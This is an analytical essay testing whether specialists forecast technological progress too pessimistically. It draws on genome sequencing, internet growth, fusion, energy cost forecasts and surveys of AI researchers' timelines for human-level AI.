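Gilbert had drawn up a schedule before the Cold Spring Harbor meeting. In a memo among the papers of the Department of Energy's *Genome Sequencing Workshop* (1986), he assumed that one worker could sequence 100,000 letters a year, so the whole genome would take one person 30,000 years. He split the job into three phases of about ten years each. In the first, thirty people would read the most interesting one percent. In the second, they would read about another ten percent at ten times the speed, and in the third they would finish the rest at ten times that speed. He concluded that the work would take thirty years "at most".

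Gilbert's schedule is already exponential, since output that rises tenfold every decade doubles about every three years. Christian Burks of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who estimated costs for the same workshop, predicted faster growth. He thought sequencing speed would likely rise tenfold within three to five years and, in the optimistic case, a hundredfold within ten to twelve years.

Two years later, a National Research Council committee set out a plan in *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988). The longest continuous stretch of human DNA sequenced by then was 150,000 letters, or 0.005 percent of the genome. The committee thought it would be a mistake to begin large-scale sequencing with existing methods. It also rejected leaving the job to ordinary research, which it expected to take more than twenty years, "if ever". It proposed spending $200 million a year over three five-year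 periods. In each period, laboratories would take on work five times as complex as in the previous one, at the same cost.

The committee wanted laboratories to be able to sequence a billion letters a year by 2000, and thought it would then be realistic to finish the genome. Sequencing three billion letters at that speed would take three years, so the work would finish in 2003. The members admitted that experts disagreed widely about the next generation of methods, including whether it would bring a large improvement or only a modest one.

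The government adopted much the same schedule. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), a joint plan by the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, projected that the work would take about fifteen years. The goal for the first five was to sequence only ten million letters of human DNA, a third of one percent of the genome, while researchers improved their methods and made maps. *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by Collins and Galas, reported that the work was on track after three years. Anyone who panicked halfway through because so little was finished had overlooked that the planners intended a slow start.

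| Forecast | Year made | Finishing date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the Department of Energy workshop | 1986 | 1996 to 1998 |
| Gilbert, with a dedicated institute | 1986 | 2016 at the latest |
| Gilbert, with no special effort | 1986 | About 2086 |
| Baltimore | Mid-1980s | About 2085 |
| National Research Council committee | 1988 | About 2003 |
| Joint government plan | 1990 | 2005 |

Researchers announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000 and the finished sequence in April 2003. The project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with a forecast of about $3 billion. The planners were almost exactly right about the date but too cautious about the quality. Bruce Alberts, who had chaired the 1988 committee, said its members had not been sure 99.9 percent accuracy was possible, and the finished sequence was 99.99 percent accurate.

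The sequence declared "finished" in 2003, however, covered about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes and left nearly 400 gaps that the methods of the time could not read reliably. Another group published the first complete human genome in 2022, adding nearly 200 million letters. If "the entire genome" is taken strictly, the planners' forecast was almost two decades too early, though a forecast of a century was still far too late.

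### Whether a trend would have given a better date

The planners and the doubters came from the same profession, so the case doesn't show that specialists forecast worse than other people. But Sinsheimer had something like the perspective Kurzweil recommends. He had followed sequencing since 1977, when the longest finished genome was that of a virus, at 5,400 letters. By 1985 researchers were well advanced in sequencing a viral genome of 125,000 letters. As a chancellor, he had also dealt with costly telescopes and wondered whether biologists were thinking on too small a scale.

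But extending the trends of the time would not have produced a better forecast than the committee's. If the longest sequenced genome had kept growing as it had between those two viruses, doubling about every 21 months, it would have reached the size of the human genome around 2011. Extending the trend in output per worker gives a much earlier date. Cook-Deegan writes in *The Human Genome Project* that the first DNA sequence Gilbert's group worked out had 24 letters and took two investigators two years, or six letters per person per year. By 1987 a skilled worker could produce 50,000 to 100,000 letters a year, so output had doubled about once a year. At 1987 speeds, a team of 300 could have finished the genome in a century. If its output had kept doubling every year, it would have finished around 1994.

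One trend therefore gives a date eight years too late and the other a date nine years too early. The committee got closer by asking which steps of the work people could automate and how much the work might improve with funding.

Much of the growth in sequencing came from greater spending. Laboratories produced about two million letters a year in 1986, by Gilbert's figure, and the project could produce more than 1.4 billion a year by late 2002, about 700 times as many. Over roughly the same period, the cost per letter fell from between one and two dollars to less than nine cents. Cheaper sequencing thus explains a factor of perhaps 11 to 22, and greater spending explains the remaining factor of roughly 30 to 60. These figures are rough because they ignore inflation and the early and late costs may not cover the same steps.

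Competition also helped. According to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, the public project sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome in its first eleven years, counting from 1988, then sped up sharply when a private company, Celera, began competing with it. This history fits a smooth doubling curve poorly.

Gilbert's forecast that sequencing would take a hundred years with no special effort may have been fair for a world without the project, but nobody can check it now. The planners could also help secure the budget on which their own date depended, which is unusual for forecasters. Baltimore's estimate proved too late, so the genome supports Kurzweil's claim that some specialists underestimate how fast their field will move, but not that specialists in general do.

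### The growth of the internet

In Kurzweil's other historical example, the internet, the numbers are better documented but the sceptics are less so. He wrote that sceptics in the mid-1980s, whom he doesn't name, dismissed the internet because it had only tens of thousands of nodes, and failed to see that yearly doubling would produce tens of millions ten years later.

In *Internet Growth (1981–1991)* (1992), the network engineer Mark Lottor reported 1,961 computers on the network in October 1985, about a tenth or less of Kurzweil's figure, and 28,174 in December 1987. Kurzweil's own numbers also conflict. He says that the technology of 1985 allowed people to add only a few thousand nodes a year, but a network of at least ten thousand nodes that doubles in a year must add at least ten thousand. Lottor's counts fit the claim of a few thousand a year better, since the network gained about 3,100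 computers between October 1985 and November 1986.

With the starting figure corrected, the growth is more impressive than Kurzweil claimed. Lottor's later surveys found about 6.6 million computers in July 1995. This falls short of tens of millions, but it is about 3,400 times as many as in October 1985, so the network doubled every ten months.

Someone who extended the exponential trend in 1985 would still have forecast far too few computers. Lottor's counts begin with 213 computers in August 1981, so the network had doubled about every 16 months between then and 1985. At that pace it would have reached some 400,000 computers by October 1995, less than a tenth of the real number. Growth sped up after 1985, as the US National Science Foundation connected universities across the country and, later, companies and the public came online.

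Some of the engineers who ran the network did follow its growth closely. In August 1990, Frank Solensky and two colleagues warned the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets the internet's technical standards, that one important class of network addresses would run out by March 1994 if people kept claiming them at the current rate. The engineers changed how they handed out addresses, and the shortage didn't come. Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrongly predicted in a December 1995 column that the internet would collapse in 1996 under its own growth, and in 1997 he ate a copy of the column in front of an audience. He had noticed the growth but doubted that his fellow engineers could cope with it.

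### Flight, atomic energy and fusion

In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for fifty years. This is a purer case of a builder who was too pessimistic. The brothers' glider had just produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. Later that year they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and found out how far they could trust those tables. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wright's estimate fits Kurzweil's claim that specialists leave future tools out of their forecasts, because it did not allow for the wind tunnel.

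The physicist Ernest Rutherford is a less clear example. *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes his 1933 remark that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", and counts 18 years from then to the first nuclear reactor. That would be 1951, when a reactor first generated electricity, but Enrico Fermi's team had started the first reactor in 1942, nine years after Rutherford spoke.

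Rutherford was talking about breaking up atoms by firing particles at them, and he was right that this takes more energy on average than it releases. He did not foresee nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. Specialists disagreed in this case too, since Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a newspaper report of the speech and within weeks had thought of a nuclear chain reaction.

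Controlled fusion, which would generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, is the standard example of specialists overestimating progress in their own field. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1976 American planners projected a demonstration power plant by about 1990 with the most generous funding, or by about 2005 with a modest budget. They expected never to build one with the smallest budget, and Congress later provided even less.

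Lack of money can't explain every delay in the field. The US National Ignition Facility, which compresses fuel with lasers, opened in 2009 with a plan to get, by 2012, more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered. Its scientists first managed this in December 2022. The partners in ITER, an international reactor in France, planned in 2006 to begin operating it in 2016, but in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034. In both cases the builders underestimated how long their own project would take, which fits the planning fallacy. The delays also fit Kurzweil's remark that people overestimate the short term, although forecasts in the field have been too optimistic from 1955 into this century, which is too long to count as the short term.

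A writer could use cases like these to argue that specialists are too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose specialists make a thousand dated forecasts and err equally often in each direction. About 500 of the forecasts will be too pessimistic, and a reader shown only six of those can't tell whether the full set contained 500 or 900.

People are also more likely to remember the cases that support Kurzweil's claim. When someone says a machine is impossible and it is then built, the remark becomes famous. If the machine isn't built, nobody has a reason to look the remark up. People who doubted flying cars in 1950, for example, were right, but they don't appear in lists of great predictions. One commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* noted that economical flying cars still did not exist in 2012, and that doing something cheaply a million times is much harder than doing it expensively once.

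### Collections of scored forecasts

A fairer test scores every forecast in a large set chosen without regard to outcome. The historian George Wise did this in *The Accuracy of Technological Forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976). He gathered about 1,500 public predictions that Americans had made in those years about new technologies and their effects on society, and compared them with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did slightly better than non-experts.

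Kurzweil compares specialists with people who take a wider view, and Wise's result gives no sign that specialists are worse at forecasting. It is a loose test of his comparison, though, because Wise's non-experts didn't necessarily track a whole field, and scoring forecasts as right or wrong doesn't show whether the mistaken experts expected too much or too little.

Richard Albright tested the wider view more directly in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright asked a panel to judge the list, and it found that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, while no other field had much more than half correct. Albright attributed the difference to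 long, steady improvements in the cost and capability of the underlying components.

Kahn and Wiener were professional forecasters who surveyed technology as a whole. They expected too much outside computing but did well within it, which supports Kurzweil's view that information technology is special. But a list of this kind can't reveal pessimism. If an innovation they expected by 2000 arrived in 1975, the panel would still mark the forecast as correct, and the list left out anything they thought would take until 2050.

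Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar pattern in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They had experts rate the accuracy of forecasts that several writers had published in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and clearly more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

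This fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim that errors grow with the length of the forecast. If people ignore exponential growth, their forecasts should be least accurate over two or three decades and in information technology, where he says growth is fastest. Kott and Perconti found the most accurate forecasts there. The forecasters may have allowed for growth in computing because Moore's law was well known in the industry by the 1990s.

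The study that comes closest to measuring lateness is *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye, Steven Charbonneau and colleagues. They collected forecasts from many kinds of publication and compared the predicted dates with the real ones. Of the nine forecast features they tested, only two affected accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, and so were forecasts from quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation. Forecasts that relied on experts had the largest share of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

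They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If Kurzweil's first claim were right, they would expect events too late more often, so this finding counts against it, at least for technology forecasts in general. Forecasters may be even more optimistic than the finding suggests, because events that still haven't happened have no date to compare with the forecast. However, the better timing of quantitative methods supports the advice Kurzweil draws from his claim, to measure a trend and extend it.

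Unlike these studies, *The Over-Optimism among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2004), by the Austrian economist Gunther Tichy, separates the experts closest to a technology from those further away. It uses a large Austrian survey from the late 1990s in which people judged the prospects of the same possible innovations and rated their own expertise on each. Those who rated themselves highest were the most optimistic. Tichy attributed this to their personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it.

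If immersion made people pessimistic, the most expert group should have been the most pessimistic, but it was the most optimistic. Tichy compared the groups' opinions with one another and not with later events, so we can't tell from his figures which group was right. The selection effect could also explain the difference, and enthusiasts may be more willing to call themselves experts.

### The falling cost of clean energy

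The evidence that experts are pessimistic is strongest in energy. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of forecasting costs. In expert elicitation, researchers interview specialists and ask for a range of likely future costs. The second method uses simple statistical models that extend past costs, either over time or as total production grows. Meng and colleagues ran the models using only the data available in various past years, then compared both kinds of forecast with the costs of six technologies in 2019.

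The models, which extended past trends, were more accurate than the experts. The real costs fell within the models' ranges much more often, and the models' central forecasts were closer too. Both methods still predicted too little progress for almost every technology, so the experts were too pessimistic, which is consistent with Kurzweil's first claim. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policy and market changes pushed costs down faster than could be predicted from past data.

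A year later, Way and three colleagues published a larger check on solar power, *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022). They examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 percent, and the actual rate to about 80 percent. The people who build such models study whole energy systems, so the underestimate came from those with a broad view of energy rather than from engineers immersed in solar cells.

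Choosing solar and wind power as examples also favours Kurzweil's claim. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected faster progress on hydrogen and carbon capture than has occurred since, and the cost of building nuclear power stations rose for decades in several countries.

In *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* (2016), Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 wind experts, whose median forecasts had costs falling by 24 to 30 percent by 2030. Wiser's team repeated the survey in 2020 and found that costs had already fallen much faster than the first group expected. The experts in the second survey forecast 2050 costs about half those forecast in the first.

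The first forecasts proved too pessimistic within five years, a period over which Kurzweil expects people to be too hopeful. Wiser and colleagues also analysed 22 leading experts as a separate group in the first survey. This group expected larger cost reductions than the other respondents, so its forecasts were closer to what happened.

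## Whether general and applied AI researchers forecast differently

Kurzweil's second claim is that specialists give later dates for human-level AI than people who watch the whole field. Researchers can test this without knowing when human-level AI will arrive, because the claim is about what people believe. The ideal test would compare general researchers with applied engineers, but surveys seldom sort people this way. They usually record an employer or a research area, which is only a rough substitute.

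### Published predictions sorted by profession

The comparison closest to the ideal is *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research project on when advanced AI might arrive. It uses public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute. AI Impacts sorted the predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It then reduced each prediction to a single date, roughly the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not.

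These are the median dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

AGI researchers gave a date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers, as one would expect if immersion in a narrower problem makes people pessimistic. But immersion can't explain why the median date in the last row, from people outside AI, is fifty years later than the AI researchers', since outsiders don't struggle with the field's technical difficulties. Kurzweil could answer that outsiders hold the linear view he finds in almost everyone. In that case AI researchers, who should be affected by both the linear view and immersion, should have given even later dates than the outsiders.

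AI Impacts also compared people who were equally optimistic relative to their own group. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was about five years among the earliest predictions and at least sixty among the latest. The gap would widen like this if the other AI researchers had ignored acceleration, because that error grows with the length of the forecast. The selection effect could also produce this pattern by keeping people who predict very late dates out of the AGI group.

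Part of the 18-year gap may come from when people made their predictions, which span at least twelve years. Someone who said "in thirty years" in 2000 and someone who said it in 2012 were equally optimistic, but their dates are twelve years apart. Over a twelve-year period, timing could explain at most two-thirds of the gap, and only if all the AGI researchers made their predictions at the start and all the others at the end.

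AI Impacts concluded that either some groups know more than others or some groups are biased, for example because the people most optimistic about a field are the ones who enter it. The earlier example of a thousand students shows how large this selection effect could be. The median estimate would be about 30 years among those who joined the field and 50 among those who stayed out. If optimism alone decided who joined, there would thus be a 20-year gap even if nobody was better informed or more pessimistic by temperament. Real career choices depend on other things too, which would narrow the gap, but opinions about AI may also vary more than in the example, which would widen it.

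People who publish a predicted date are probably also unusual in any profession. AI Impacts looked briefly at a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers. Surveys include people who would never have published a prediction, so the large gap between the published predictions of AI researchers and outsiders may partly reflect who chose to speak publicly.

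### Hanson's question about subfields

Forecasts may differ between professions because different kinds of people joined them. The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, instead asked specialists about their own subfields of AI. This allows a comparison between their views of those subfields and researchers' views of AI as a whole.

Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, began with the area he knew best, the use of probability in AI. After a conference on the subject, he guessed that in twenty years the area had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

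If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same average pace, it needs another T/f − T years. A subfield that covered 5 percent in 20 years would need 380 more years, and one that covered 10 percent would need 180. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Over the next five years he put the question to other researchers he met. Some of their answers, with the time each implies at a constant pace, were:

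| Researcher and year | Area | Distance covered in 20 years | Further time implied | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 years | None noticed |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10% | 180 years | None noticed |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 years | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 years | Speeding up |
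| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Reasoning with constraints | 10% | 180 years | Slowing down |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 years | Speeding up for five years |

Hanson asked people to judge their area as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't look back and define the field as only the topics that had gone well. Two researchers gave less gloomy answers, saying that programs for solving constraint problems had already reached or passed human ability twenty years earlier.

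AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later converted about fifteen of the answers Hanson had collected into dates for human-level AI, with a median of 2392. Researchers who were asked directly about human-level AI in surveys of the period typically said it was thirty or forty years away.

Specialists' answers about their own work implied that human-level AI was centuries away, while researchers who thought about AI as a whole said decades. This looks like strong evidence for engineer's pessimism, but Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, suggested in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that the shorter estimates might be the wrong ones. She argued that asking when human-level AI will arrive invites the inside view, which tends to give dates that are far too early. Hanson's question invites the outside view because it starts from past progress. If Grace is right,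 researchers were too optimistic about AI as a whole, and their answers about their own work were the better guide.

Grace also offered less interesting explanations. Hanson's sample was small, he asked his question in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own opinion. Researchers might also expect a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI even if the others progress slowly, or they might have good reasons to expect progress to speed up.

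If a subfield covered 5 percent of the distance in the past twenty years, the rest would take 380 more years at a constant pace, but only 39 if the pace has been doubling every ten years and continues to do so. So a researcher could answer "5 percent" to Hanson and "forty years" to a survey without contradiction. Only four of Hanson's respondents said progress was speeding up, while three saw no change, two saw it slowing and the rest gave no answer. But as Grace pointed out, some people may expect steady exponential growth without thinking of it as acceleration.

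### The same question in larger surveys

AI Impacts put a version of Hanson's question into its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. It asked which area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked in it, and what share of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. AI Impacts used 107 answers and projected each forward, assuming a constant rate of progress. The median answer implied human-level ability in 2056. The survey also included a direct question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year given for an even chance of HLMI was also 2056.

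The conflict between Hanson's results and the direct forecasts had disappeared. The survey assigned many of its questions to respondents at random, so the match can't easily be explained by differences between the people who answered each question. On average, these researchers were no more pessimistic about their own area than about AI as a whole.

Some differences within the 2016 answers do fit Kurzweil's idea. Respondents who named a broad area, such as machine learning or deep learning, implied a median date of 2052, while those who named a narrower one, such as robotics, implied 2064. AI Impacts noted that one might expect the reverse, because machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do. But the twelve-year difference is not very reliable. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, because the group sizes, 69 and 70, add up to more than the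 107 answers in the analysis.

Time in the field made a much larger difference:

| Time in the area | Number of answers | Median date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |

The method of calculation can make veterans look more pessimistic than newcomers even if long immersion hasn't affected their judgment. Suppose the pace in a subfield doubles every five years, and that one researcher joined it five years ago and another twenty years ago. They agree on how much progress each year brought and how much work remains. If extrapolating from the average pace since the newcomer joined gives another 30 years, the same calculation for the veteran gives 64, because the veteran's average includes the slow early years. If the doubling continues, the work will take ten more years.

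AI Impacts, not the surveyed researchers, calculated these dates. It assumed a constant pace of progress, although 67 percent of respondents had said progress in their area was speeding up. AI Impacts gives this as a possible reason for the veterans' later dates, and adds that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

Experience also explains part of the gap between the two surveys, since Hanson only asked people with at least twenty years in their field. But the eight comparable people in the 2016 survey still implied a much earlier date than his respondents. Hanson had included areas such as reasoning by analogy, which none of the machine learning researchers named. A survey of people who publish at machine learning conferences will mostly reach those who work in areas where machine learning works well.

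*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 that repeated the question. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and the median answer implied that a researcher's own area would reach human level in 19 years. When asked directly about HLMI, respondents gave it an even chance of arriving within 24 years. The 19-year figure does not account for acceleration, which 60 percent of respondents reported, so including it would make the projection even shorter.

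Engineer's pessimism predicts the opposite order, in which specialists see their own area as further from success than the field as a whole. A typical area should reach human level before machines can do every task, so the 2023 result doesn't show that researchers were especially optimistic about their own work, nor does it suggest they were especially pessimistic.

Another result from the same survey further supports the idea that thinking about details leads to later forecasts. Some respondents answered questions about jobs instead of tasks. They first considered four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, then named one they expected to be among the last automated, and finally estimated when machines could do every occupation. Their forecast was about seventy years later than the HLMI forecast, although the two goals are nearly the same.

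Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they mention the sequence of questions about particular jobs as one possible cause. If that is the cause, a few minutes thinking about the difficulties of real work can change a long-range forecast by decades. The wording differed in other ways. For instance, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

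When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category. People may see the difficulties most clearly in the work they know best. Respondents may also have reasoned that people would still be needed to build the machines that automate other jobs.

A 2019 survey casts doubt on how closely researchers connect their forecasts for particular tasks with their forecasts for AI as a whole. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked machine learning researchers to each predict when AI would reach three milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry as well as a shop assistant. They also predicted when machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Those who expected the milestones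 early were not noticeably more likely to expect this broader achievement early. Three milestones are a small sample of anyone's views, but on Kurzweil's account, researchers who saw large obstacles in particular tasks should have given later dates for the broader achievement too.

### Employer, research area and seniority

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether researchers' careers predicted when they expected human-level machines. Whether they worked in academia or industry made no statistically significant difference, and neither did their number of citations or the years since their first degree. When all the characteristics were analyzed together, only the wording of the question predicted the dates. Zhang and colleagues warned that even their significant results would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing many characteristics at once.

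This is weak evidence that a researcher's employer doesn't affect their forecast, because 289 people were too few to measure the difference precisely. In one of the published analyses, academics put human-level machines about 9 percent further away than others did, but the margin of error runs from 22 percent closer to 53 percent further. The typical forecast was about forty years, so academics may have been nine years more optimistic than industry researchers or more than twenty years more pessimistic. That range includes a gap as large as the 18 years AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and their colleagues.

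The 2023 survey, which had more respondents, produced similar results. Grace and colleagues used public information to check the careers of 369 respondents and found that most characteristics were not significantly related to forecasts. Neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Seniority had seemed to matter in 2016, when people with less time in the field and fewer citations tended to expect HLMI sooner, according to a review of earlier surveys by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

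Researchers' specialities didn't seem to affect their forecasts much either. The 2022 survey covered authors at two machine learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added four other venues to reach a wider range of specialities. The 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences and those who had not gave HLMI dates only about three months apart.

Two other factors did affect forecasts in 2023. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The form of the question mattered even more. People asked when there would be an even chance of HLMI answered 17 years on average, while the answers of people asked for probabilities at fixed years implied 34. That 17-year difference is almost as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the published predictions.

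These surveys are also poorly suited to finding a difference between general researchers and applied engineers, because they probably include few general researchers. Only 7.6 percent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Company researchers were also less likely to respond, and their share of respondents was about three-fifths of their share of nonrespondents. Most of the comparisons are therefore between different kinds of academic specialists.

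### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, began a more varied survey in June 2025, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute asks the same people for new forecasts about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. It pays participants and adds prizes for accuracy to encourage them to give their real opinions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

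Murphy and colleagues recruited experts whom governments might consult about AI. The 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The computer scientists came mainly from lists of highly cited researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers. Members of the public answered the same questions, as did superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts.

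The four groups of experts showed no systematic differences, and the gaps between them were small and rarely statistically significant. If working closely on AI made people pessimistic, computer scientists and industry staff should have expected less progress than economists and policy specialists, who work less directly on it.

Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. Their disagreement with each other accounted for 51 percent of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Since the professions barely differed, most of the disagreement must have been between people in the same profession. An AI researcher's job title is therefore a poor guide to whether they expect fast or slow progress.

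The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts that could be compared, and more in 21 percent. Similarly, people outside AI gave the latest dates in AI Impacts' collection. The panel is better evidence because everyone answered the same questions in the same months, whereas the people in the older collection chose whether and when to publish.

But the first three surveys don't test Kurzweil's long-range claim very well. Many of their questions covered the years up to 2030 and topics such as electricity use, private investment and self-driving taxis. A person can expect rapid technical progress and still think that companies and regulators will adopt it slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth survey, which was a better test because it asked members when they expected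 AGI. If immersion in a field affects forecasts, a breakdown of those dates by profession should show larger differences than the earlier questions did.

Profession is also a poor proxy for whether someone does general or applied work. Of the 76 industry respondents, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Several of these companies openly aim to build AGI, so their researchers may be general researchers, unlike most academics. Other industry respondents may have worked only on a single product. If half the industry respondents gave early dates and the other half late ones, their average could match the academics' even though neither half agreed with them.

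The panel may also underrepresent the people at the centre of AI development. About 3.5 percent of the industry specialists on the recruitment list took part, compared with 8.5 percent of the computer scientists. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of the experts the institute originally set out to represent but only 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the laboratory staff who answered, which raised their share to 16 percent and left the main results unchanged. But weighting can't correct for any difference of opinion between the staff who answered and those who didn't.

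### Access to the strongest systems

In *Why AI Experts' Jobs Are Always Decades From Being Automated*, Hoskins (2023) contrasted surveyed experts, who thought AGI was around forty years away, with leading AI developers in Silicon Valley, who expected radical change within a decade. One explanation is that academics lack access to the strongest systems. Staff at AI companies can use new models before release, read unpublished results and see how much models improve with more computing power. Few universities can afford to train models large enough to find this out themselves.

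For example, OpenAI finished training its GPT-4 model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For seven months, OpenAI staff could base their forecasts on a system that most academics had never used. Even a lead of a few months could make the two groups' forecasts differ by many years, because new systems can change people's forecasts dramatically. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date in Grace and colleagues' surveys moved 13 years earlier. If laboratory staff revised their forecasts by the same amount when they first saw such systems, they would have disagreed with academics by more than a decade until the academics revised theirs too.

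Under the access argument, the people closest to the work should expect faster progress than others, which is the opposite of Kurzweil's claim. A gap caused by access should also shrink when a company releases its model and grow again when the company builds a stronger one, whereas one caused by immersion should last as long as people stay in the same job, whatever models they have seen.

Selection could produce early forecasts among laboratory staff too. Employees who own shares in an AI company also benefit when others believe in rapid progress, which may affect their forecasts. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these causes from access.

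The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could distinguish selection from early access to new models, because it follows the same people over several years. Some of its academics will probably move to AI laboratories during that time. If those who move already gave earlier dates than their colleagues, selection contributes to the difference. If their dates become earlier only after the move, and the dates of those still in academia also become earlier once the new models are public, access is the better explanation.

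## Dates AI researchers gave, checked against events

Two founders of AI research expected human-level machines far too soon. Herbert Simon, an economist, wrote in a 1960 essay, reprinted in a 1965 book, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected people to have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Both men were general researchers forecasting decades ahead, the range over which Kurzweil expects specialists to be too pessimistic.

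Simon's error is too large for any neglect of acceleration to offset. If the rate of progress had doubled every ten years since 1960, the 66 years to 2026 would have produced as much progress as nearly 1,400 years at the 1960 pace, and machines still can't do all human work. So if Simon assumed a steady pace when he forecast 20 years, he left out more than 98 percent of the work.

### How common the early optimism was

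Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and traced many old predictions to their original sources. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing better machines, with explosive results, in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his forecast had moved from 16 years away to 24.

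Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerated some of the optimism. Simon's sentence about "any work" comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. A 1970 *Life* article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

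According to the same article, most of those who dismissed talk of independent machines were engineers working on computer hardware. If so, the applied engineers were the pessimists, as Kurzweil would expect, but they were closer to the truth than the general researchers. However, the article is unreliable and contains many errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

A 1972 survey is better evidence because it didn't depend on anyone remembering a striking remark. Its 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so nearly three-fifths of the respondents were too optimistic.

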